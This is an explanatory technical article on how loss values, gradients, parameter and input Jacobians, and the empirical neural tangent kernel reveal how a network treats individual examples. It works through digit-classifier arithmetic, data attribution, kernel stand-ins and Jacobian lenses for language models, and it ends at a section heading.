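# Loss, Gradients and Jacobians as Evidence of How a Neural Network Treats Individual Data Points

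## The signals and what they are meant to show

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine what it computes, until its errors on a set of examples are small. This requires a loss, which measures the network's error on an example, and a gradient, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce that error. A related quantity, the Jacobian, describes how the network's outputs respond to small changes. Researchers also compare all three across examples to infer which examples the network handles alike.

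Someone with a trained network and several thousand examples may want to sort the examples by how the network treats them, which need not match how a person would sort them. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) count this kind of map of the data among the central goals of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) took up the problem to explain a puzzling result. They had trained a network to align satellite images with maps of building outlines, using training maps that were themselves badly aligned. After three rounds of training and realigning, the median error had dropped from 18 pixels to 3.5. They proposed that the network averages out the labelling errors of inputs it treats alike, and they needed a way to measure which inputs those were to check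 this explanation.

### The signals in one small classifier

Our example is a network that classifies images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is 784 brightness values. These feed into a layer of 100 hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the pixel values, adds a constant (its bias), and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. Ten output units each take a weighted sum of the hidden values and add a bias, giving one score, or logit, per digit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The network has 79,510 parameters, counting all weights and biases.

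The per-example loss is the training error on one example, here the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct digit. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

The loss gradient is the derivative of that loss with respect to every parameter. Each of its 79,510 entries is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training on the example moves the parameters a small distance in the direction opposite to the gradient, from θ to θ − ηg, where θ is the parameters, g is the gradient and η is the step size, or learning rate.

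The parameter Jacobian, J, leaves the loss out. It contains the derivatives of the ten logits with respect to the parameters, and it is the same whatever label the image carries. The loss gradient follows from it by the chain rule, as Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, sets out:

g = Jᵀ(p − e)

Here p is the list of ten probabilities and e is a list with a 1 at the labeled digit and 0 elsewhere. Changing an image's label from 4 to 9 changes g but not J. Charpiat and colleagues preferred derivatives of the output for this reason. They point out that, late in training on noisy labels, the loss pushes each output in a more or less random direction, set by the label noise the network has not fitted.

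The input Jacobian contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels of an image, and describes the network's local linear map at that image. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. It describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change, which is why people also call it the curvature.

| Signal | Size for one image in the digit classifier | Depends on the label? |
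|---|---|---|
| Per-example loss | 1 number | Yes |
| Loss gradient | 79,510 numbers | Yes |
| Parameter Jacobian | 10 × 79,510 | No |
| Input Jacobian | 10 × 784 | No |
| Hessian | 79,510 × 79,510, about 6.3 billion | Yes |

All of these signals are computed at one setting of the parameters, so anyone who reports them has to state which checkpoint, or saved copy of the parameters, they used. How much the choice matters depends on the stage of training. Ren followed a digit classifier for 1,000 passes through its data and found the first 30 or so messy. After that, the strength of the influence between digits still changed considerably, but the ranking of which digits most affect which stayed fairly stable.

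The dot product of two gradients is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Dividing it by the lengths of both gradients gives the cosine, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same direction). For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and a cosine of 0.96. Making the first gradient ten times longer raises the dot product to 240 but leaves the cosine unchanged. The term "gradient similarity" can refer to either measure. After a small training step on one example with learning rate η, the loss on another falls by roughly η times the dot product of their gradients, or rises if the dot product is negative. Taking dot products of parameter Jacobians instead, for every pair of examples, gives a table called the empirical neural tangent kernel.

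### Three meanings of "handled alike"

Two examples are behaviourally similar if the network's outputs on them respond alike to changes in the input, the weights or the training data. Matching outputs are not enough. Charpiat and colleagues dismiss comparing outputs as uninformative because the same output can arise for different reasons, and *On the Interpretability of Regularisation for Neural Networks Through Model Gradient Similarity* (2022) makes the same point.

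Both works turn instead to a relation that runs through training: how far does a step on one example move the output on the other? For a network with a single output f, Charpiat and colleagues consider a small parameter change, along the gradient of f at x, that raises f(x) by ε. The output at another input x′ then changes by ε times

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

If k is close to 1, the network can hardly change its output on x without changing its output on x′ by as much. If k is close to 0, it can change one output without changing the other. The measure is asymmetric because only x appears in the denominator. The cosine is a related measure that is symmetric.

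Training on one example can harm the network's predictions on another that is linked to it in this way. Ren gave a digit classifier one training step on an image of a 4, with a deliberately large learning rate to make the effects visible. The predictions on an image of a 0 hardly changed, but on an image of a 9 the probability of 4 rose, so the network links the two digits closely. If that rise lowers the probability of 9, the loss on the 9 increases and the two loss gradients have a negative dot product. A researcher who looked only at loss gradients might then classify the two images as opposites, even though their Jacobians overlap heavily.

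The third meaning, mechanistic similarity, is usually the one people care about. Two examples are mechanistically similar if the network computes its outputs on them with the same internal parts in the same way. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed gradient similarity as a proxy for this. Their intuition was that gradients will be large and similar inside a module that both examples use.

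An idealised case shows why that might work. Suppose that in the digit classifier one hidden unit responds only to sevens with a crossbar and another only to plain sevens, that no other unit is active on either, and that each unit alone suffices to produce the answer 7. The network then classifies a crossed and a plain seven with the same probabilities but uses a different hidden unit for each. Erasing the crossbar would put only the first answer at risk. The weights into and out of the first unit have zero gradient on the plain seven, and those of the second have zero gradient on the crossed one. The gradients overlap only on the ten output biases, which every image shares. If each unit outputs a value of 5 on its own kind of seven, the cosine between the two gradients is below 0.04. The remaining similarity comes entirely from the two images having the same answer, and it can be considerably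 larger in a real network, where the parts are never so separate.

Real classifiers do reach the same answer in different ways. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an older, non-neural classifier that recognised horses in photographs with excellent accuracy. The researchers computed which pixels each decision relied on and clustered the resulting heatmaps. Some decisions relied on the horse and rider, some on wooden hurdles and other riding scenery, and others on a source tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Without the tag, the classifier no longer recognised such a picture as a horse. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the answer changed from car to horse. A neural network trained on the same images relied on the horse and rider, but it used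 a different shortcut for aeroplanes, recognising them partly by the plain blue padding at the image borders.

The same difficulty is harder to spot in language models. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have memorised the fact, or it may be inferring the answer from a Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, separated such cases for three models. They isolated the name heuristic by using invented people, about whom a model cannot have memorised anything. As examples of guesswork, they used answers that changed when they paraphrased the question. They then traced which internal computations mattered by corrupting the model's internal values and restoring them one place at a time. Exact recall depended on processing in the middle layers, as earlier work had reported, whereas guesses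 and heuristics depended on late layers at the last word of the prompt. They also re-examined 1,209 prompts that earlier researchers had used to study factual recall. By their count, 510 probably invite a heuristic, and 365 concern facts too obscure for the model to have plausibly memorised.

A model may use more than one mechanism even for a narrow task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) looked for circuits in pairs of variants of the same task. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that suffices to reproduce a behaviour. Each variant's circuit also worked for the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs.

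### Why not compare activations

The obvious alternative is to compare activations, the values that the network's units output for a given input. Computing them takes one forward pass and no derivatives, and many published maps of data use them.

One trouble is choosing where to look. Some layers capture detail and others more abstract properties, and Charpiat and colleagues object that any choice of layer, or of weights for combining layers, is arbitrary. Gradients settle the matter in a less arbitrary way. For a weight that carries activation a into unit j, the derivative of the output is a multiplied by the effect of unit j on the output. In a network without shared weights, the dot product of two such gradients is therefore a sum over all activations in all layers,

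Σᵢ λᵢ aᵢ(x) aᵢ(x′)

where λᵢ reflects how strongly the units that receive activation i affect the output on both examples. The network itself supplies the weighting.

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) raise a deeper objection in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They argue that activations can contain structure that comes from the data and that the model never uses. Suppose a network takes in two numbers that, plotted as a point, always lie on a complicated curve, but computes with them as if they were independent. The curve will still show up in the activations, and a researcher may mistake it for something the network has learned. In their view, the weights contain the model's whole functional structure "because they are the model". *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) treats the two more evenly, with activations representing information and weights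 reading, transforming and writing it.

Readers of Chughtai and Bushnaq's essay replied that one can alter a feature found in the activations and see whether the output changes. They also replied that a layer's activations are a good place to start because they contain everything the model needs for its prediction. Those defending the essay conceded that its argument is not conclusive. The objection also partly applies to gradients. A weight of zero still has a derivative, so an activation that the network currently ignores enters the sum above as long as the unit at the other end of that weight affects the output.

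One drawback of gradients is their size. *Neural Random Projection* (2020) notes that each example's gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters, and seeks a smaller representation that needs only a forward pass. Another drawback is that different parameter settings can implement the same function but give different gradients. In the digit classifier, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes no prediction. But it makes the gradients for the outgoing weights ten times larger and those for the incoming weights ten times smaller, so the cosine between two images' gradients can change. Adam and colleagues give this symmetry as a reason for distrusting the raw magnitude of weights and gradients. Activations have the same problem, because the unit's output also grows tenfold.

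### Why the mechanisms are hard to read directly

These signals are useful partly because it is hard to list a network's mechanisms and look up which ones each example uses. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The components of the architecture (neurons, whole layers, and the attention heads that move information between words) often do not correspond to single intelligible computations. Methods that decompose activations fit simpler functions in place of the network's own, which makes it difficult to relate their explanations back to the parameters that perform the computation.

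Bushnaq and colleagues instead split the weights themselves into many simple components, chosen so that each input needs only a few of them. They did this for a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Some components that the method marks as unimportant for an input evidently still matter in combination. When the researchers searched for harmful ways to remove such components, the removals found after 20 steps of search shifted the model's output distribution by 0.83 (in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions), and those found after 320 steps shifted it by 40.2. Cao and colleagues have since applied parameter decomposition to Qwen-3-8B, a far larger model, by tying each weight component to the activation features it reads or writes. Scale may therefore be a lesser obstacle than tracing behaviours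 through the components, which Bushnaq and colleagues did by hand and for only a few behaviours.

We can compare training signals without knowing what the parts are. The comparison shows only whether two examples depend on the same parameters, and they may do so for uninteresting reasons, as the two sevens do through their output biases.

A researcher first picks a signal that suits the kind of similarity being studied, computes it for every example at one or more checkpoints, and compares pairs of examples or clusters the whole set. The researcher then checks for confounds, which are anything other than a common mechanism that would produce the same groups. Examples might be grouped because they share a label or an answer format, such as a letter or True/False, regardless of what the questions ask. The groups that remain are hypotheses, which the researcher tests by changing the inputs,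 retraining without some of the examples, or looking for the circuit.

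## What a gradient and a Jacobian record about one example

Two examples can have similar loss gradients because the network processes them similarly, makes similar errors on them, or both. Separating these contributions algebraically shows why changing one label can make two parallel gradients point in opposite directions.

### From output error to loss gradient

For an example whose correct class is y, the loss is

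ℓ = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) with respect to the logit zₖ is exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pₖ. If k is the correct class, the term −z_y adds −1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is therefore the output error p − e, the predicted probabilities minus the label. A parameter can affect the loss only through the logits, so the chain rule multiplies its effect on each logit by that logit's error and adds the products, which gives g = Jᵀ(p − e).

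The gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of J, which has one row per logit, and the weights are the errors. Suppose the digit classifier is given an image of a 4 and assigns a probability of 0.7 to 4 and 0.3 to 9. The errors are −0.3 for 4, 0.3 for 9 and zero for the rest, so the gradient is the 9 row minus the 4 row, multiplied by 0.3. The other eight rows do not contribute to the gradient, but the Jacobian contains all ten, so it records how small changes to the parameters would move each logit on this image.

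The gradient's length also depends on the errors. If the classifier later gives the same image 0.999 for 4 and 0.001 for 9, and its Jacobian has not changed, the gradient is 300 times shorter. *On the Interpretability of Regularisation for Neural Networks Through Model Gradient Similarity* points out that loss gradients shrink as training approaches a minimum, while the derivatives of the outputs need not. Unless the researcher normalises the gradients, their dot products late in training are therefore largest for examples the network still gets wrong.

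### Activations times errors

The gradient of a single layer's weights is an outer product of two vectors. Let the layer multiply its input activations a by a weight matrix W, and let d be the backpropagated error, the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The weight Wᵢⱼ, which connects activation aⱼ to output i, has the gradient dᵢaⱼ, so the whole gradient matrix is daᵀ. In the digit classifier, 100 hidden activations and ten errors determine all 1,000 weight gradients of the output layer. *Backward Lens* (2024) uses this form to study the gradients of language models.

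For two examples, the dot product of these matrices splits into two ordinary dot products:

Σᵢⱼ dᵢaⱼ d′ᵢa′ⱼ = (d·d′)(a·a′)

*ResRL* (2026) proves this for the output layer of a language model, and the same steps work for any linear layer. A bias acts like a weight on a constant activation of 1, so a layer with biases contributes (d·d′)(a·a′ + 1). Adding up the layers gives the dot product for the whole network:

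g·g′ = Σ (d·d′)(a·a′), summed over layers

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) calls this calculation the "ghost dot-product" because it never constructs the full gradients.

The digit classifier's pixel values and hidden activations are never negative, so the factor a·a′ cannot be negative in either layer. A negative similarity between two images' gradients must therefore come from opposed errors.

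In text, the same layer operates at every position, where each position holds one token (a word or part of a word). The gradient is then a sum of outer products, one per position, and the dot product runs over all pairs of positions:

g·g′ = Σₜ Σₛ (dₜ·d′ₛ)(aₜ·a′ₛ), summed over layers

Two 500-token texts form 250,000 token pairs per layer, and the third token of one text can match the four-hundredth of the other. In the inner layers, dₜ also includes the effect of position t on the loss at later positions, which use information from t through attention.

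Some positions in a text contribute more to the gradient than others. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) explains that, at the output layer, each position contributes an outer product of its output error and its final activations, and the length of that contribution is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The error has a length of at most 0.015 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.99, and at least 0.99 if it gave that token a probability of 0.01. For activations of equal size, the less expected token therefore contributes at least 66 times as much. The gradient of a long text may mostly reflect a few words that the model failed to predict.

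*Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) shows that averaging the errors and the activations over a text before multiplying them gives the exact gradient if, within each example, errors and activations do not vary together across positions. Otherwise, this shortcut can fail. For example, if two positions have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and errors (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the average error is zero, so the shortcut gives the layer a gradient of zero. The real gradient is a matrix with entries 1, −1, −1 and 1. *AlphaToken* (2026) avoids the problem by keeping tokens separate and scoring each one against the tokens of a validation set.

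### How a label reverses the sign

Suppose a final layer has two classes and no biases, and the activations of two examples, A and B, point in the same direction. B's activations are about 0.18 times as long as A's, which makes the network less confident about B but does not change the cosine.

| Example | Probabilities | Label | Output error | Cosine with A's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | class 1 | (−0.1, 0.1) | |
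| B | (0.6, 0.4) | class 1 | (−0.4, 0.4) | +1 |
| B, relabelled | (0.6, 0.4) | class 2 | (0.6, −0.6) | −1 |

With the original label, the dot product of the errors is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The lengths of the errors are 0.141 and 0.566, whose product is also 0.08, so the cosine is +1. After relabelling, the dot product is −0.12 and the product of the lengths is 0.12, so the cosine is −1, even though the network computes exactly the same thing for B in both cases.

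The change does not affect the parameter Jacobians. Each logit in this layer is the dot product of a weight vector with the activations, zₖ = wₖ·a, so its derivative is a with respect to wₖ and zero with respect to the other class's weights. Neither derivative depends on the label, and the Jacobians of A and B have a cosine of +1 throughout.

With two classes, the output error is always a multiple of (−1, 1), so the errors of any two examples have a cosine of either +1 or −1, depending only on whether their labels agree. With more classes, the cosine can take other values, but it still depends heavily on the labels. If an untrained digit classifier gives every digit a probability of 0.1, the errors for two images have a cosine of +1 if their labels match and −1/9 if they differ. The cosine between two examples' gradients for the output weights is the cosine of their errors times the cosine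 of their activations. Two images whose activations have a cosine of 0.8 therefore have gradients with a cosine of 0.8 if their labels match and about −0.09 if they differ. Clustering these gradients would largely recover the labels, even though the network has not yet learned anything about digits.

The reversal is correct for predicting what training will do, because a step on the relabelled B pushes the logits in the opposite direction. It is misleading only if we use it to judge whether the network processes A and B alike.

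### What one training step does to another example

A gradient step on example x changes the parameters by Δθ = −ηg. To first order, the loss on another example x′ changes by its own gradient g′ times that displacement:

Δℓ′ ≈ g′·Δθ = −η g′·g

The next term in the expansion is ½η² gᵀH′g, where H′ is the Hessian of the loss on x′. It shrinks with the square of the learning rate. Wang and colleagues found that on the language model GPT-2, the first-order estimate was generally within 10% of the actual change, and that adding this second-order term brought the error below 4%.

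They used the estimate to divide credit for a whole training run among its examples. Their method builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players according to what each adds to every possible group. Computing it normally requires retraining the model on many subsets of the data. To first order, however, the effects of the examples in a batch simply add up, so each example's share at a given step is its own dot-product term, and its total is the sum over steps. The dot products changed in a sensible way during training. General text contributed heavily at first, whatever the target task, and text relevant to the task dominated later. A similarity score from a single checkpoint can miss this. (Influence functions, by contrast, use curvature to estimate the effect of reweighting an example at the end of training.)

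The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most large models train with Adam, an optimiser that uses a running average of past gradients and divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. This rescaling can reverse the predicted effect. Suppose the gradients on x and x′ are g = (10, −1) and g′ = (1, 2). Their dot product is 8, so a plain step on x lowers the loss on x′. Adam's first step moves both parameters by the same amount, which in effect replaces g with a multiple of (1, −1). The dot product of (1, −1) with g′ is −1, so the loss on x′ rises.

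Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, trained the same architecture on the same data with both optimisers and estimated each example's contribution by retraining on random subsets. The values for the two optimisers had a correlation of only 0.058. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since Wang and colleagues warn that values from retraining are highly unstable. Ding and colleagues also report correlations of both 0.11 and 0.74 between plain-gradient scores and true contributions under Adam, so the size of the problem is unclear. Their corrected score, which uses Adam's actual update, had a correlation above 0.99.

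Following the outputs instead of the loss separates the network's part in the effect from the label's part. The logits on x′ change by

Δz′ ≈ J′Δθ = −η J′Jᵀ(p − e)

The matrix K(x′, x) = J′Jᵀ contains the dot products between the Jacobian rows of the two examples, and for the digit classifier it is 10 by 10. Multiplying by the output error on x′ turns the change in logits into a change in loss:

Δℓ′ ≈ −η (p′ − e′)ᵀ K(x′, x) (p − e)

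The labels affect only the two errors, not K. This explains the result for the 4 and the 9 in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, where K was large for the pair but their labels pulled the logits in opposing directions.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) studies language models that refuse harmless requests. It uses the output version of this formula to work out how training on one prompt changes the response to another. The analysis covers only the first token of the response, because a response is a sequence of tokens.

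### A similarity measure built on outputs

Charpiat and colleagues chose the label-free half of this formula. Their measure for a single output extends to networks with several. The desired change at x then becomes a vector v, and the smallest parameter change that produces it also moves the outputs at x′ by

K(x′, x) K(x, x)⁻¹ v

The inverse works out which combination of output gradients yields v at x, and K(x′, x) carries that combination over to x′. To get a symmetric score, they normalise on both sides,

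K(x, x)^(−1/2) K(x, x′) K(x′, x′)^(−1/2)

and average the diagonal entries. An example compared with itself scores 1.

If two examples have a perfect score, their gradients point in the same direction. In a network with one output and a final linear layer, the gradients must also have the same length, because the derivative with respect to the output bias is 1 on every input. The derivatives with respect to the final layer's weights are the last hidden layer's activations, so those activations match too, and so do the outputs. Charpiat and colleagues also prove that, in networks without shared weights, equal gradients imply that every activation able to affect the output is equal, which is close to mechanistic similarity. The proof covers only exact equality and gives no comparable guarantee for a pair that scores 0.9.

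The result is weaker when a network uses the same weights at many positions. A convolutional network applies the same small filter across an image, and the filter's gradient is the sum of the contributions from every position. Two images can therefore have matching gradients even if the relevant features are in different places, because only the sums have to agree. The same is true for text, where a layer's weights are applied at every position.

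Adding up an example's cosines with the rest of the dataset also gives a count of its neighbours. On the toy task of fitting a sine wave, this count fell in inverse proportion to the wave's frequency, which makes sense because a faster wave forces the network to treat nearby inputs differently. The researchers suggest that if an example has almost no neighbours, the network can memorise it without disturbing the others.

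They then returned to the satellite images, where a network trained on misaligned maps had cut the median error from 18 pixels to 3.5. Write ŷⱼ for the prediction on patch j and ỹⱼ for its noisy label. At a minimum of the squared error, the total gradient is zero:

Σⱼ (ŷⱼ − ỹⱼ) ∇ŷⱼ = 0

Taking the dot product with ∇ŷᵢ, for any patch i, replaces each gradient with a similarity:

Σⱼ (ŷⱼ − ỹⱼ) k(xⱼ, xᵢ) = 0

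So the similarity-weighted average of the predictions in the neighbourhood of patch i equals the same weighted average of the noisy labels. If the label errors are independent and centred on zero, they partly cancel in this average. With weights wⱼ that sum to 1, the remaining noise is √(Σⱼ wⱼ²) times the noise in a single label. This factor is 1 for an isolated patch and 1/√N if all N patches are alike.

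Charpiat and colleagues estimated a noise reduction factor of 0.02, with little variation across patches and training rounds. This is the same reduction as averaging about 2,500 equally similar patches, and it would shrink an 18-pixel error to less than half a pixel. They estimated an average gap of 4.4 pixels between a patch's prediction and the average prediction of its neighbours, which is close to the remaining error. This suggests that most of the label noise has gone and that the remaining error comes from averaging over patches that actually differ.

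The explanation is plausible, but the calculation does not prove it. The calculation bounds the distance from a prediction to the average true label of the neighbourhood, and that average may differ from the patch's own true label. It also assumes that label errors are independent, but if a whole map is shifted, its patches share the same error. The nearest neighbours mostly looked reasonable, with similar buildings and vegetation, although the researchers could not always see why the network had grouped them.

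### The empirical neural tangent kernel

The empirical neural tangent kernel combines the matrices K(x, x′) for every pair of examples into one matrix. For N examples and C outputs, it has NC rows and NC columns. If we stack the outputs of all the training examples into one vector and their errors into another, one small step of gradient descent on the whole set changes the output vector by −η times the kernel times the error vector.

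If the kernel stayed fixed, it would determine the whole course of training. Each of its eigenvectors is a pattern of output changes across the dataset, which the kernel scales up or down without changing its shape. The network would fit the patterns with large eigenvalues first. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) explains that the kernel stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide networks. In real networks it changes, and *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) reports that deep learning theorists define feature learning as this change. The paper adds that the definition is precise but hard to interpret. A kernel computed at the last checkpoint therefore describes how the finished network would respond to further training, but may not accurately describe how training produced that network.

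In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how much of a trained network's behaviour the kernel captures by building a simpler stand-in for each of several classifiers. They reduced the kernel to one number per pair of examples by adding the dot products for matching outputs and normalising, so that identical inputs score 1. The stand-in receives only a list of an input's similarities to the training examples. For each class, it computes a weighted sum of these similarities, with weights fitted to the training labels. If the similarities capture what the network relies on, the stand-in should be confident about the same test examples as the network.

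Engel and colleagues used Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree, to compare the probabilities that the network and its stand-in gave to the correct class. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, τ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. A τ of 0.70 means that, for about 85% of pairs of test examples, both models gave the higher probability to the same example. Their test accuracies also differed by at most about two percentage points. The researchers rightly give accuracy less weight, since two classifiers can be equally accurate but make mistakes on different examples.

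They compared several kinds of similarity on an image classifier, ResNet18, and on BERT, a language model that they trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical:

| Similarity used by the stand-in | τ, ResNet18 | τ, BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter Jacobians, normalised | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Parameter Jacobians, not normalised | 0.66 | 0.5 |
| Activations from several layers | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Activations from the last layer | 0.63 | 0.52 |

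Jacobians clearly did better on BERT. On ResNet18, where the researchers tested a single network, activations from several layers did almost as well. On a second measure, how often the network and its stand-in made the same mistakes, last-layer activations did better on BERT, scoring 0.91 against 0.67 for normalised Jacobians. Which similarity is more faithful depends on what the stand-in has to reproduce.

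They also ran a test with a known answer. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the training images and changed those images' labels to one target class, so that the network learned to predict that class whenever the square was present. They then flagged a test image as tampered with if at least three of its five most similar training images had the square. Measuring similarity with normalised Jacobians caught every test image with the square and raised almost no false alarms. Using last-layer activations missed about half of them, and fewer than 2% of the flagged images had the square. Using activations from several layers worked almost exactly as well as using Jacobians. The test shows that last-layer activations can lose a shortcut the network uses, and that the shortcut can be recovered without computing Jacobians.

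The researchers found that the weight behind a decision was spread over whole classes of training images, and they never saw a handful of images dominate. They warn that showing someone only the five most similar images can mislead. The full calculation is also slow, taking 389 hours for ResNet18. An approximation that compresses each Jacobian to 10,240 numbers took just over one hour, but it lowered τ from 0.78 to 0.74.

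A kernel can reproduce a network's outputs well without matching its internal features. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) tested whether the two match in small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. These networks were already known to solve the task with waves of particular frequencies. The kernel's leading eigenvectors lined up with those waves, and the alignment rose fastest around the time the networks abruptly began to generalise. In Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, the leading directions also matched grammatical features, such as parts of speech, better than the main directions of variation in the activations did. The modular-addition result is the stronger evidence because the correct features were known in advance.

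### The input Jacobian

Everything so far concerned derivatives with respect to parameters. The input Jacobian asks instead how the outputs change with the input, and in one kind of network it reproduces the output exactly. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Jacobian Representation of Neural Networks*, prove that a network of linear layers and ReLU units (the kind in the digit classifier's hidden layer) satisfies

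f(x) = ∇f(x)·x

provided it has no biases. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The proof differentiates that relation. Another way to see it is that, for a given input, each unit is either on or off. With that pattern fixed, every layer is a matrix, and the network is their product.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

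f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

At (3, 1) both units are on, the output is 8 and the derivatives are (3, −1). The dot product of the derivatives and the input is 9 − 1 = 8. At (1, 3) the unit that compares the two inputs is off, the output is 4 and the derivatives are (1, 1). The network applies a different linear map on each side of the line x₁ = x₂.

Biases require one more term, the sum of each bias times the derivative of the output with respect to that bias. If the comparing unit has a bias of −1, the output at (3, 1) falls to 6. The derivatives with respect to the input are still (3, −1), so the input term is still 3 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 8. The bias term is −1 × 2 = −2, which brings the total to 6. The digit classifier has biases, so multiplying its input Jacobian by the input does not reproduce its logits.

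*Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019) uses the Jacobian to examine how a network denoises an image. Each row of the Jacobian gives the weights with which the network combines noisy pixels to estimate one clean pixel. Like classical methods, the network takes local averages, but it adapts them to the content of each image, which preserves details such as edges.

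If two inputs switch on the same units, their input Jacobians are identical, and the network has literally applied the same linear map to both. The comparison also escapes a weakness of parameter gradients: as Srinivas and Fleuret note, rescaling a hidden unit's weights without changing the output leaves the input Jacobian alone. The price is that an input Jacobian describes the function near one input and says nothing about which parts compute it. Two different circuits with the same local behaviour have the same input Jacobian. (Researchers also use the variance of input derivatives over training as a difficulty score.)

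### Extensions to language models

Language models are not piecewise linear, because they divide activations by their overall size, multiply some signals by others, and use attention weights that depend on the input. The ordinary Jacobian times the input therefore does not equal the output. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) restores this equality by treating some of these factors as constants.

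The Swish function, x·sigmoid(x), illustrates the method. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary derivative is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18, which doesn't match the output. If we freeze the sigmoid at 0.88, the derivative is also 0.88, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct 1.76. Golden freezes the corresponding factors in the activation functions, the normalisation and the attention weights, and calls the result the detached Jacobian. This changes only how the derivatives are calculated, so the model's predictions stay the same.

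For models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the detached Jacobian reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻³ at lower numerical precision. These Jacobians had very low rank, meaning that a few directions accounted for most of their output. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", leading output directions corresponded to the predicted word "most" and, in several models, to words about bridges and local geography.

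The tiny error is less informative than it looks, because many matrices turn a given input into a given output, and freezing the non-linear factors guarantees that this one does. Golden states that the match holds only at the exact input and fails even for nearby inputs. The detached Jacobian shows how the input flowed to the output given where the model attended, but not why the model attended there, which may be what distinguishes two examples.

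Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic take derivatives with respect to internal activations in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). At each token position, a language model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change in this vector at layer ℓ and position t changes the final vector at the same position and later ones:

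J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average runs over positions and 1,000 prompts. An activation is read by multiplying it by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual last step, which converts a final vector into scores for every word in the model's vocabulary. The top-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model produce, on average across contexts.

In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the copying, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the output. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and chose soccer. When they swapped the soccer direction in its activations for the rugby direction, it named rugby.

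To check that these directions were special, the researchers split ordinary activation vectors for various concepts into a combination of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for another concept's lens part put the new concept in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Components that have little effect on what the model reports can therefore dominate the similarity between whole activations.

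The J-lens can read only concepts that a single token can express, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), its readings in the last layers show only what the model is about to output.

The averaging matters more for comparing examples. Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over prompts because the Jacobian for one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to express a concept with how it uses that concept in that prompt. The averaged matrix is the same for all prompts, so comparing two J-lens readings amounts to comparing activations after a fixed transformation.

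In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that the average Jacobian in four open language models did not resemble any of the individual Jacobians that went into it. They show that the lens amplifies a direction according to the product of three quantities: how large its effect is, how steady the effect is across later positions, and how consistent it is across contexts. A direction that raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half has an average effect of zero. An instruction such as "today is opposite day" could cause such a reversal. A researcher who wants to know whether two prompts use the same concept differently needs the Jacobian for each prompt.

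In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) interpret the lens differently, as an estimate of the expected future output that mostly reflects a few concepts and the next few tokens. Ostrow and colleagues object that part of the argument assumes normally distributed activations, which transformers are known not to have.

### The training Jacobian

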